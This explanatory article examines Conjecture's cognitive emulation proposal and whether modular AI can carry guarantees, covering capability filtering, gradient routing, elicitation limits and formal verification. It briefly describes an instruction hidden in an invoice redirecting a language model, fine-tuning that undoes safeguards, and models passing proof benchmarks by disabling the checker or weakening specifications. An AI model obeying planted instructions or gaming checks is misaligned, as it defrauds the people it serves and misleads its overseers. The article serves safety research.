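# Can a modular AI system come with guarantees about what it will do and why?

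## What does the promise say, and what is a modular, legible AI system?

A modular AI system consists of separate parts, each with a stated job, that exchange data in specified formats. Some parts are ordinary programs, and others are trained models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The usual alternative is to train one big model and give it the whole task. Software engineers have built modular systems since at least the 1970s, because a team can read, test and replace a small part far more easily than a large one. Some AI safety researchers hope the same approach will make capable AI predictable enough to rely on.

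In July 2023, Conjecture claimed that AI made from small, understandable parts would come with guarantees about what it will do and why. The London company, which Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in March 2022, built its safety strategy on that hope. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a community that trained and gave away some of the largest open language models of its day. Whether anyone can deliver such guarantees depends first on what the parts are and how they fit together.

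### Modules, interfaces and legibility

In an end-to-end system, one trained model maps inputs to actions. The developers choose the training data and the objective, and an optimisation procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. The system may work very well, but it contains no intermediate steps that the developers specified and could point to afterwards. In a modular system, the developers specify the steps. A module is a part with a stated job that exchanges data or requests with other parts only through interfaces, which are the declared forms for those exchanges. A learned module gets its behaviour from training, as a language model does, while the other modules run written code.

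An invented example is an assistant that pays a small firm's invoices. A language model reads each invoice and fills in a form with the supplier, the amount, the order number and the supplier's bank account. Plain code compares the form with the firm's purchase orders. If they disagree, another language model drafts a query to the supplier. If they agree, a payment module, also plain code, instructs the bank to pay. Under the firm's two rules, the assistant may pay at most £5,000 a day and may pay only registered payees.

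One could build the same assistant end to end, by giving a single model the firm's inbox, the bank login and a paragraph of instructions containing both rules. That would probably be quicker, but the owner couldn't point to where the £5,000 limit is enforced, because it would depend on the model's tendency to follow the instructions. In the modular version, the limit can be a few lines in the payment module that the owner's accountant can read.

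The interface between the reader and the matching code helps in a similar way. It accepts only an amount, an order number and other such fields, so anyone can see exactly what passed from one module to the other. But it doesn't check whether the contents are right. Suppose a repair company sends an invoice for £480, the reader enters £4,800, and the purchase order is an open one for repairs up to £5,000. The entry is in the right format, the matching code finds no mismatch, and the payee is on the register, so the firm overpays by £4,320 without breaking either of its rules.

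A system is legible if a competent person can read it and correctly understand it in the time available. If a bookkeeper has forty invoices to approve before lunch, a record that would take her an hour to understand is not legible to her that morning. Code can be illegible even when people wrote every line of it. Conjecture's December 2024 roadmap, *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, retells a former Oracle employee's anecdote about the code of the Oracle database. By this account, nobody understands the program, which has millions of lines and thousands of interacting flags, and every change requires a test run of several days on a cluster of machines. The story is second-hand, but many programmers will recognise the situation.

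### The promise in four parts

Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) defines the company's proposed design, cognitive emulation (CoEm), as an AI system that follows the same reasoning processes that people use to solve tasks. It contrasts this with models such as GPT-4, whose users are stuck when an answer fails and may not notice when one is wrong. Conjecture proposed to build systems component by component, train models for specific, predictable tasks, use language models sparingly and keep a person in the loop. It ruled out uncapped scaling, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and training an end-to-end policy, which covers the whole path from input to action. The company accepted that its systems would be less powerful than the superintelligence other laboratories were aiming for, and considered this an advantage.

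Conjecture promised that a CoEm system, if "done well", would shift the danger from misalignment, where the system pursues something its makers did not intend, to misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. During development, its makers "should always have a clear overview" of its capabilities. During deployment, they would have "guarantees about what the system will do, why it will do it", and an opportunity to intervene.

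That sentence contains four promises, and a system can satisfy one without satisfying the rest. The overview covers the system's abilities. Before the firm switches on the invoice assistant, its developers should be able to list what it can do and, though this is harder, what it cannot. The guarantee of *what* the system will do needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what it must or must not do. The firm's two rules are nearly specifications, but somebody still has to decide whether a "day" ends at midnight or at the bank's cut-off time, and whether a refund increases the amount left under the limit.

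A guarantee of *why* requires the reasons the system gives to be the real causes of its actions. Suppose the assistant pays the repair company and logs the reason "matches order 1172". The log entry is a faithful explanation only if the match caused the payment. If a bug makes the payment module send the money whether or not there is a match, the entry is true but does not explain the payment. A firm could have an unbreakable cap of £5,000 without knowing why any particular payment went out, or a perfect account of every payment without a cap.

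Conjecture promised least about intervention. It promised only an opportunity to intervene, and a button that halts all payments provides one even if the bookkeeper doesn't learn in time that she should press it.

### Magic

The thinking behind the promise goes back to Conjecture's February 2023 post *Cognitive Emulation*, which announced the company's new research direction. The stated goal was to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) Conjecture wanted AI that people can keep within known limits, as a step toward AI that they could leave unsupervised. The post's central term is "Magic", which means computation that works although nobody understands how. Most of modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and the company granted that much of human intuition is too.

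Conjecture complained that AI developers obtain new abilities by adding Magic. They put more computing power into a black box, which develops internal procedures they cannot inspect. The known patterns in how models improve with size do not predict which abilities will appear. The company pointed out that people found many of GPT-3's abilities long after OpenAI had released it. Nobody can tell when a system becomes dangerous without knowing what it can do.

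Conjecture expected many useful functions to need some Magic, so it proposed using Magic as rarely as possible and keeping a clear record of where and why. The invoice assistant, for example, has to read invoices in any layout, sometimes from a crooked photograph, and it would be very hard to write rules that cover them all. Conjecture modeled the record on the programming language Rust, which by default protects programmers from a common class of memory errors. A programmer who needs to step outside that protection must mark the passage with the keyword "unsafe". Two of the invoice assistant's four modules would carry such a mark.

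The comparison is a good one, and it brings out two difficulties. The first is that a mark in Rust shows where a fault can start, but the damage may turn up anywhere in the program, just as the misread £480 starts in the reader and turns up at the bank. The second is that a programmer cannot read a language model the way she can read an unsafe passage of code. Conjecture wrote of minimising the number of times one has to use uninterpretable methods, but that number is a poor measure of how much depends on them. For example, a program might call a language model only once and then do whatever the answer says.

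Human-like reasoning does not remove the Magic either. One reader of the February post, who described himself as a middling chess player, objected that most of his ability to see good moves comes from an opaque intuition, which he trains by practice and cannot put into words. He thought AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program, played in a similar way. This is a problem for Conjecture, which wanted its systems to play chess well for the same reasons that people do. But its case rested less on human thinking being transparent than on its being familiar. People have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably and how it goes wrong, and a system that failed in human ways would at least fail in ways that laws and institutions already expect. That is a reason to prefer human-like failures to alien ones, but it does not guarantee what a system will do.

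### Does having parts help by itself?

The most important objection for the rest of the proposal came from another commenter under the Conjecture post, who wrote that Conjecture had assumed an architecture of many components would be interpretable and easy to redirect. A multi-component AI does not automatically have these properties. Its designers must show why their specific architecture is more interpretable, correctable or robust than some alternative, and a system does not become interpretable merely because it outputs its plans.

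For example, suppose we rebuilt the invoice assistant from four language models that send each other free-text messages, and gave each of them the bank login. The new version would have as many parts as the old one, and every message would be in plain English. But there would no longer be a single place where the £5,000 limit applies, and a sentence buried in a supplier's invoice might pass from model to model until one of them acted on it. The system would also be harder to correct. Someone who reworded the reader's instructions to fix one supplier's invoices might change the messages that the other three models receive, with effects that nobody could work out in advance.

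A reader with a background in neuroscience answered that the critic was too pessimistic, because the developers of a CoEm could read and edit every connection in it, wipe its memory, and rerun it through test scenarios many thousands of times. Nobody can do any of this to a human brain. But all of it is also true of an end-to-end model, so it gives no reason to think that dividing the system into parts helps.

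The objection shows that modularity is not enough, but modularity could still be useful or even necessary. Conjecture had also asked for more than modularity. In its February post, it required that the pieces not "leak", meaning that nothing unaccounted for should happen in the background without an explicit marker. But the post gave no example of a design that met this condition. By the time of the roadmap, the company had in effect accepted the critic's view. It wrote there that complexity "is almost always what happens" when builders add simple features to a system, even though one might expect the system to stay simple.

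On 9 March 2023, Orpheus16 and NicholasKees asked for the missing details in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a list they drew up with a third person after a few hours of discussion. They wanted to know what the building blocks would be, which past work had shown how to build powerful systems that people can understand, and what would count as an experiment within the programme. They thought the passage on minimising Magic was "where the juice is" but was hardly explained. They asked how someone who understood a system's present abilities would predict its later ones, and whether the approach could compete with approaches that rely on Magic. They also asked what Conjecture meant by calling people "retargetable", given how hard it is to change the goals of a neighbour who is as clever as you are.

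Leahy replied under the post that these were great questions and that the company planned a follow-up within a couple of weeks. A later reader, Mikhail Samin, asked whether the answers were still coming, and nobody replied to him there. Conjecture had warned in February that it would hold back most technical details because other developers were racing towards powerful AI, which may explain part of the silence. Its later writings answer some of the questions in passing. The roadmap names building blocks and models from the history of software, such as the relational database and the type systems that catch a programmer's errors before the program runs. It offers very little on retargeting people or on forecasting what a well-understood system will later become able to do.

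### The roadmap and what came of it

The roadmap of December 2024 has five phases. The first is infrastructure, a hosted platform called Tactics. A programmer writes a short routine that calls a language model, sometimes in a single line, and the platform runs it as a web service, handling the database, log-ins and scaling. Phase two is a new language, CTAC (for "Cognitive TACtics"), which is about halfway between a programming language and a set of prompts. It was inspired by Ltac, the language that users of the theorem prover Coq use to manage a proof in progress. Ltac has, for example, a command that tries a step and restores the earlier state if the step fails. In phase three, "horizontal scaling", developers would add many tasks of similar difficulty while keeping the whole system coherent. In phase four, "vertical scaling", they would deepen the models themselves by teaching them selected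 pieces of knowledge and checking after each one how the model had generalised. Phase five is cognitive emulation, which means programs that emulate human thought and still scale to large problems.

Tactics was the part of the roadmap that became a public product, and CTAC ran on it as what Conjecture called "an early proof of concept". The company said that it had also done a fair amount of work on the last two phases and had built debugging tools that were not ready for wider release. It described the phase-four research as "highly speculative", and it could not afford to train the Empty Language Models (models that learn patterns before they learn facts) that this research was leading to. In 2023, seventeen months earlier, the company had announced guarantees as a consequence of the design. The roadmap mentions formal guarantees only once, among the things that the ability to add and remove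 a model's knowledge "should make possible", which made them a hoped-for result of research that the company could not afford.

The demonstrations from that month were modest. Conjecture's *Building an Infinite Craft clone with Tactics* describes remaking a web game in which players combine words to make new ones, and Conjecture followed it a week later with a tutorial on writing a text-based game. These show that the platform saved programmers work, but they are not evidence about whether a CoEm system would be safe. In August 2025 Conjecture was advertising for new partners for Tactics, "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". In March 2026 Leahy, until then the chief executive, announced that the Conjecture project was ending, and he became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI. In June 2026 Conjecture's website still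 described, in the present tense, a team building CoEm systems for customers.

Conjecture made the promise but never publicly showed a system that fulfilled it. The promise may still be sound. Other people have built modular systems and proved or measured things about them, often without Conjecture in mind, and their results are equally relevant to the promise.

### Four things a guarantee could be

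Neither the 2023 introduction nor the roadmap specifies what kind of guarantee the company meant. A useful guarantee is a claim about behaviour that holds under stated assumptions, with a stated strength and evidence that others can check. At least four quite different kinds of claim fit that description.

One kind of guarantee is a proof relative to a mathematical model. An engineer models the payment module, the inputs it can receive and the replies the bank can give, then proves that no possible run pays out more than £5,000 in a day. The result is certain for the system as modelled, but it does not cover anything the model leaves out, such as a second program that uses the same bank login.

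A statistical bound is weaker but applies more widely, because nobody has to understand how the module works. If the reader gets the amount right on all of 3,000 invoices drawn at random from the firm's post, the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about one in a thousand. The bound no longer applies if the invoices change, for example because the firm takes on suppliers abroad.

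The firm can also enforce a constraint at run time with a reference monitor, a small piece of ordinary code that every payment must pass through. The monitor adds up the day's payments and blocks any that would break the limit. The constraint holds however badly the language models behave, as long as the monitor works and no payment can bypass it.

The last kind is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. It can combine the other three kinds with judgements that no proof or test supplies, such as that the firm could survive losing £5,000 on a bad day. Of the four, only the safety case addresses the question the owner presumably cares about, but the argument is no stronger than its weakest step.

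The differences show up when something goes wrong. If the reader misreads £480 as £4,800, the monitor correctly lets the payment through because the day's total is still under the limit. The proof that the assistant never exceeds the limit still holds, and the statistical bound allows for occasional errors like this one. Only the safety case had to establish beforehand whether the firm could tolerate such an error.

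## What can developers know about the system's abilities before release?

A developer who wants the clear overview that Conjecture promised needs to list both the system's permissions and its abilities. The permissions are the tools each module may call, the data it may read and the accounts it may use. Developers can find these in the design, since somebody had to write each one into the code or the settings. The abilities of a learned module are everything it could do if someone prompted, equipped or retrained it in the right way. Nobody wrote these down, and most of them are latent, meaning that they have nothing to do with the module's job and may never show while it does that job.

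For the invoice assistant, the two inventories look roughly like this:

| Module | Permitted to do | Able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader (language model) | Receive one invoice and return four form fields; no tools or accounts | Read invoices, translate, write software, answer medical questions, follow an instruction hidden in an invoice, and an unknown number of other things |
| Matching code | Read the form and the purchase orders; report a match or a mismatch | What its code does |
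| Query writer (language model) | Receive a mismatch and write an email to the supplier | Much the same as the reader |
| Payment module (code) | Tell the bank to pay registered payees, up to £5,000 a day | What its code does |

To make the list of permissions complete, developers have to check the settings of the outside accounts the system uses as well as their own code. Suppose the payment module uses a bank login that can also register new payees. The module's code never does this, but a later version might, and so might anyone who stole the password.

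The entries for the two language models are only a sketch, and they would still be a sketch if they ran to fifty pages. The reader needs one skill, turning an invoice into a form, and a general-purpose language model brings thousands of others with it. Most of them can do no harm here. The reader may be able to write a superb begging letter, but the form has nowhere to put one. Its ability to follow instructions matters more. If a fraudster hides a sentence in an invoice, the reader might enter the account number that the sentence asks for, and then only the register of payees would stop the payment. The query writer is more worrying, even if it is the very same model, because it writes free text to people outside the firm. (Some abilities arise only when modules work together, and neither column would include them.)

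Developers can reduce a model's latent abilities by moving skills out of the model and into code that people can read, or by building a model that has fewer skills to begin with.

### Skills stored as code

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and make better and better tools. GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits what the player is carrying and has already done. Voyager then finds the five most relevant programs in its library of stored skills and gives them to GPT-4, which writes a new program that may call the old ones. The game runs the program, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, Voyager adds the program to the library under a short description. If not, GPT-4 gets the reason, for example that the player is two planks short or that Minecraft has no acacia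 axe, and tries again. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

Much of what Voyager learned is stored in its library. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new Minecraft world with four tasks it had not seen. It completed all four in each of three attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, depending on the task. Without the library, it averaged 26 to 36 rounds and failed once to make a diamond pickaxe. AutoGPT, a different agent that had solved none of the four tasks, solved three of them at least once when given Voyager's library.

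This attracted Conjecture, whose roadmap calls Voyager one of its early inspirations. The roadmap describes a similar system that controls the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer, and says that by default nothing would limit what such a system might learn or do. But everything it learned would be an ordinary JavaScript program. People could review each skill before it ran, or write the skills themselves. They could also measure the programs, for example by cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program, and send back any that were too complex to check.

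The roadmap also shows how a skill library can become hard to review. In one Voyager run, Conjecture found sensible skills such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre", but also overly specific ones such as "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A good programmer would have written one mining function that takes the material and the amount as inputs. A reviewer who finds "mineFiveCoalOresV2" has to work out how it differs from the first version and which of the two other programs call. With a few hundred entries like these, the library still lists every skill but is no longer legible.

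Reviewers can't rely on the labels either. A language model chose the word "safely" in that file name, and another wrote the description under which Voyager stored the program. The copy of GPT-4 that checks programs before they enter the library also makes mistakes. It once failed to recognise that a player holding spider string had beaten a spider, and the opposite mistake would let a faulty program into the library. Even a perfect library covers only the skills written so far, so it puts no limit on what the system may learn if the developers let GPT-4 keep writing new ones after release.

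### Models with fewer abilities

The simplest way to give the reader fewer abilities is to replace it with a small model trained only for that job. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used such a model to sort documents. They further trained a small language model on 198,184 examples and had it return a single number, the probability that a document concerns biological threats. The model may have learned other things, but it can output only that number.

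A narrow training set does not guarantee narrow abilities, though. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) mentions a small network that learned to compress images of handwritten digits. Although it was trained on only half of the ten digits, its compressed code was good enough to reconstruct images of the other half. A model trained only on invoices may likewise be able to read other documents.

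O'Brien and colleagues wanted their sorting model to help keep a whole topic out of a general language model. They used harmless facts about biology as a stand-in for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Their filter passed any document with few or no suspicious terms, which covered more than 90 per cent of the training data, and the sorting model could examine the rest. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch, with and without filtering. The strictest filter skipped the sorting model and removed everything with suspicious terms, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. Even with the sorting model, filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training computation, and the team saw no decline in the filtered models' performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version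 of the biology test that hid the alternative answers.

They next tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on the forbidden topic. Attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training. The team acknowledged that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms and that an attacker who can run a hundred can probably run thousands more. They thought that collecting good enough text would be harder. But the filter didn't help when the team put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, because the filtered models could still use it. A module that reads documents from strangers will often have such passages in its prompt.

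Filters that keep or remove whole documents also miss stray passages. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They removed individual tokens about medicine from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored near chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as this model did, compared with about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole-document filtering. Token filtering also withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times as well as a leading method for making a finished model unlearn something.

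Filtering depends on labels, and nobody can label a training set of that size perfectly. Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted topic but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a set of small corrections to all the parameters. With gradient routing, developers block or shrink the corrections outside a chosen region whenever an example concerns the unwanted topic. Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a network, directed the topic's corrections to them during training, and deleted those neurons afterward.

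They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and tried to remove whatever it had learned from stories mentioning trees, forests or woodland. When they labelled every such story, removal by plain filtering was the hardest to undo by retraining the model on 64 of the stories. When they labelled only some, routing did better than filtering, apparently because the model also used the spare neurons when learning from the unlabelled stories, so the rest of the network learned less from them. But routing made the model worse on all the other stories, and the more text they routed, the worse it did.

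A larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters and twenty words connected with virology, gave weaker results. Deleting the region damaged the model's handling of general text even more than its handling of virology, and the team had to repair the model with some extra training. After the team also retrained it on two virology examples, its prediction error was 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology and 0.03 higher on general text. The difference between these increases is real, but the model had forgotten little about virology.

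Selective gradient masking, a December 2025 refinement by a group at Anthropic and elsewhere, is less damaging. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted topic. Text clearly about that topic changed only the reserved part. For a share of the other text, they switched that part off so that the model learned to work without it. All remaining text trained the whole network as usual. At the end, they set the reserved part to zero.

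In one experiment the team removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that had learned from stories in Spanish and English. Even when the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish, some 144 million tokens, the model retained as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. In another experiment they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, which made training on everything else about 5 or 6 per cent less efficient. The model then needed 350 steps of retraining to recover its knowledge of biology, compared with 50 after a standard unlearning method. Strictly filtering the training data also led to a figure of 350 steps, but the filter had removed the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well.

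Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, used the same idea to build a model with a small removable block for each of four subjects, which were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can turn on any combination of blocks. They call the blocks modules, but the blocks don't have declared interfaces like those in the invoice assistant. One training run replaced five separately filtered models and used a fifth of the compute. In tests on models of up to five billion parameters, removal worked better in the larger ones. The blocks would extend to abilities the security principle of least privilege, which is to give each user or program only the permissions its task requires. But the team used only half a million tokens of retraining per subject to test whether the removed abilities could be restored,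 and they expected a better-equipped attacker to recover part of what was missing.

In all of this work, researchers removed stand-ins for dangerous abilities, mostly from models far smaller than those in commercial use. *DETER* (2026), which combines filtering with training that pushes a model away from medical text, explicitly does not claim that its results extend to hazardous abilities or to models much above a billion parameters. These methods also require a topic that someone can recognise in a text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. The owner of the invoice assistant has most reason to fear a tendency of this kind, that the reader will obey a sentence in an invoice.

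A small firm would buy a finished model. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes adding removable parts to models of up to 32 billion parameters that others had already trained, then using routing during further training. This can confine what the new training adds, but the model still contains everything it learned earlier.

### Empty Language Models

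Conjecture ran into the same obstacle. Filtering and routing remove a named topic from a model that learns everything else. Conjecture wanted to start with a model that knew very little and add to it. In "deliberate teaching", the fourth phase of its roadmap, developers would add one piece of knowledge at a time, check what the model had learned from it, and undo the step if something unintended happened. The roadmap gives the example of a model that learns human psychology from programmers' code comments.

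Developers can't properly establish what a finished model is able to do, because nobody knows everything that is already in it, and Conjecture thought that finding out by reverse engineering "seems hopeless". It therefore proposed the Empty Language Model, which would start with patterns alone, so that developers could add the facts an application needs one by one. They would then know both what information had gone in and what the model had generalised from it, which the company called cognitive provenance. An invoice reader built this way might come with a short list of abilities, because the developers had put in so few. Conjecture could not afford to train an Empty Language Model, so it worked on fine-tuning existing models instead. It wrote that it had made significant progress and thought it knew "how to get all the way", but it presented no results.

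Apart from the cost, it isn't clear that patterns can be separated cleanly from facts. Cloud and colleagues note that a good knowledge of biology already includes much of what someone needs to make a biological weapon, so a model could gain an unwanted ability from facts that each seemed harmless. The developers would also have to find out what the model had generalised after every lesson, which would require testing unless researchers learn to read it from the model's internal computation.

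### Why tests give a lower bound

A model that passes a fair test of some ability has that ability, but a failure tells developers only that the model didn't succeed with the prompts, tools and amount of effort used in that attempt. A measured ability is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and recent work shows that its true ability can be much higher.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), more capable models built scaffolding (prompts and supporting code) around a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini. The small model did better with scaffolding than on its own in all 72 runs. The scaffolding added an average of 0.275 to a score of about 0.49, and the best version reached 0.91. Some of the gain came from the more capable models, which had done much of the reasoning in advance. But a developer who tested only the small model on its own would have badly underestimated what other people could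 do with it. The invoice assistant is also a scaffold around two language models, so testing those models separately could underestimate the assistant's abilities.

Models also perform better when they use more computation to answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of models with larger budgets of tokens and repeated attempts, but with only one simple scaffold. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound because more elaborate methods might well have done better.

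Further training can bring out abilities that no prompt reveals, even when no one intends it to. O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts how a trained model processes a topic. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid it. A firm that fine-tuned a model on its own old invoices could likewise revive an ability that earlier tests had missed.

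A badly made test can also overstate a system's ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the standard biology test, which offers four options per question. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. Without that kind of check, developers can't treat a score as a lower bound on the system's ability.

More testing does not solve the problem, because testers can't look for an ability that nobody has thought of. The firm can estimate an upper limit on the reader's error rate by testing it on a sample of invoices, but there is no complete set of possible abilities to sample from.

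### What belongs in the overview

The developers of the invoice assistant could write out part of the overview in full: the four modules, every permission, and all the code for matching and paying. If the assistant had a library of skills, they could include each one, as long as they stopped the library from growing. If they had trained the reader themselves, they could list every document it was trained on, although they could tell little from that list about what the reader had learned.

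For the language models, developers can only report samples. An entry should state that testers made, say, 400 attempts to produce malicious software with certain prompts and tools, after a certain amount of retraining, and that none succeeded, rather than that the model "cannot write malicious software". Figures such as the 10,000 steps of O'Brien and colleagues and the half-million tokens of Roland and colleagues are useful because anyone can ask whether a real attacker would go further. The owner can accept such an entry for the reader, since the output of any ability discovered later must still fit into four fields on a form. The query writer's emails can carry almost anything a language model can write, so the owner would need many more attempts before its entry was very useful.

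## What can be proved or measured about a single module?

In the inventory of the invoice assistant, the entry for the payment module is "what its code does". Anyone can read the code to find out, but programmers often misread code, and tests cover only the cases somebody thought to try. For ordinary code, developers can go further and prove that a property holds on every possible input. Nobody has yet done this for anything like a commercial language model, so developers have to count the errors that the reader and query writer modules make on a sample of inputs.

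### Proofs about ordinary code

A machine-checked proof requires a program, a specification in a formal language, and an argument that every run of the program satisfies the specification. A proof checker checks each step of the argument and rejects it if any step doesn't follow, so people have to trust the checker but not whoever wrote the proof.

The payment module can be proved never to exceed its £5,000 daily limit. It keeps a running total of the day's payments, starting at zero, and pays an invoice only if doing so would keep the total at or below £5,000. The total therefore starts within the limit and stays within it after each payment, however many invoices the module handles.

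Programmers have done this for much harder programs. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which parts of the machine. According to Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind it, seL4 consisted of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 the group finished proving that 7,500 of the lines of C never do anything that an abstract specification of the kernel doesn't allow. Among other things, this means that the kernel never crashes. People wrote the proof by hand and a computer checked it. It is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. Designing, programming and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, though that included a lot of new research and new tools.

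The guarantee also depended on a trusted base, the parts that the team assumed were correct. *seL4*, an article from 2010, lists these as the hardware, the assembly code, the startup code and the compiler (which translates C into machine instructions). The team later shortened the list. Klein, Andronick and colleagues' *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* describes a proof that the translated code correctly implements the C program, and another that the kernel enforces its access rules. The proofs now cover several kinds of processor, according to Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*. The hardware stays on the list because a proof about a program can't stop a memory chip from failing.

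No tool can take any program and any specification and always report correctly whether they match. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program would ever pay out more than £5,000. Someone could then take any program that makes no payments and add a line at the end that pays out £6,000. The new program would break the limit exactly when the old one finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any program finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

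But the theorem still allows proofs about many particular programs. A checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer is still useful, and programmers can make such failures rare by writing loops that clearly end and adding notes on why each step is safe. The seL4 team designed their kernel to keep the proof manageable. If a developer can't prove that her payment module stays within the limit, she can rewrite the module until the proof succeeds.

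### Can AI systems write the proofs?

Proofs of this kind are still rare because they take so much skilled labour. If language models could write the code and the proof together, a small firm might be able to afford such proofs, and the checker would catch the models' mistakes.

In 2025 the results depended heavily on the language. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested models on 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language in which whoever writes a proof has to supply its steps. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6 per cent of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3 per cent, but a valid proof for only 4.9 per cent at the first try. A model specialised in proving theorems reached 11.2 per cent. Letting a model correct its proof up to 64 times, using Lean's error messages, raised the success rate to 20.1 per cent at best.

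Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested nine models on a much larger collection. Each model received a formal specification and had to write both the program and the proof, usually with five attempts. At least one model succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find most of the proof automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, a similar system for Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model for each language solved 67.5, 30.9 and 17.9 per cent respectively. Among the Lean tasks taken from other benchmarks, at least one model solved 25.4 per cent of those from VERINA but only 8.1 per cent of those from CLEVER, which was designed so that the specification reveals as little of the program as possible.

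Progress has been fast, at least in Dafny. On an older test, in which models add missing proof hints to an existing program, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in the study by Bursuc and colleagues a little over a year later. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's figures are probably higher. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines, which is about the size of the invoice assistant's payment module but far smaller than a kernel. Researchers have begun to set larger tasks. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* also uses a benchmark in which models complete and repair proofs inside an existing codebase.

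### What the specification leaves out

The checker can't verify that the specification is the one people wanted. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for solutions that switched the checker off or replaced the specification with one that is always true. In a random sample of the solutions that passed, about 9 per cent still had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language.

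Specifications are easy to get wrong because people leave out what seems obvious. Even for removing one item from a list, Ye and colleagues needed three conditions: the new list is one item shorter, the items before the removed one stay as they were, and the items after it each move up by one place. Without the last condition, a program that has to remove the 3 from the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could return 1, 2, 4, 4 and still be proved to meet the specification.

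The short proof about the payment module has a similar gap. It shows that the running total never exceeds £5,000, but the owner cares about how much money leaves the bank. Suppose the module pays £5,000 in the morning, then processes a supplier's credit note and records it as a payment of minus £3,000. The total falls to £2,000, so the module can pay another £3,000 in the afternoon. It has now sent out £8,000 in one day, and the proof is still correct. A module that never paid anybody would also satisfy the specification.

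A proof therefore moves the work of checking from the code to the specification. That is usually a good trade, because the specification can be much shorter, and the firm's accountant could spot the problem with credit notes if somebody showed her the rule in plain English. (Whether correct modules add up to a correct assistant is another matter.)

### Bounding a neural network

A learned module has a mathematical definition, even though it has no code that anyone can reason about line by line. In a common kind of neural network, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A verifier takes such a network and a set of inputs, and tries to prove that the output stays within certain bounds for every input in the set.

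Suppose the firm had a tiny network that scored how far an invoice differs from its purchase order. The inputs x and y are the two amounts, scaled so that both lie between 0 and 1, and the score s comes from two neurons:

a = ReLU(x − y)

b = ReLU(y − x)

s = a + b

The firm wants to prove that s never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method is to calculate the range of possible values at each step of the network. Since x and y lie between 0 and 1, x − y lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of b, so s lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the 1.5 limit, because the method doesn't account for the fact that x − y and y − x can't both be positive.

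The verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least y, then b is zero and s equals x − y. If x is smaller than y, then a is zero and s equals y − x. Both differences are at most 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. If the firm had asked for a limit of 0.8, the same search would have found a counterexample, x = 1 and y = 0, with a score of 1.

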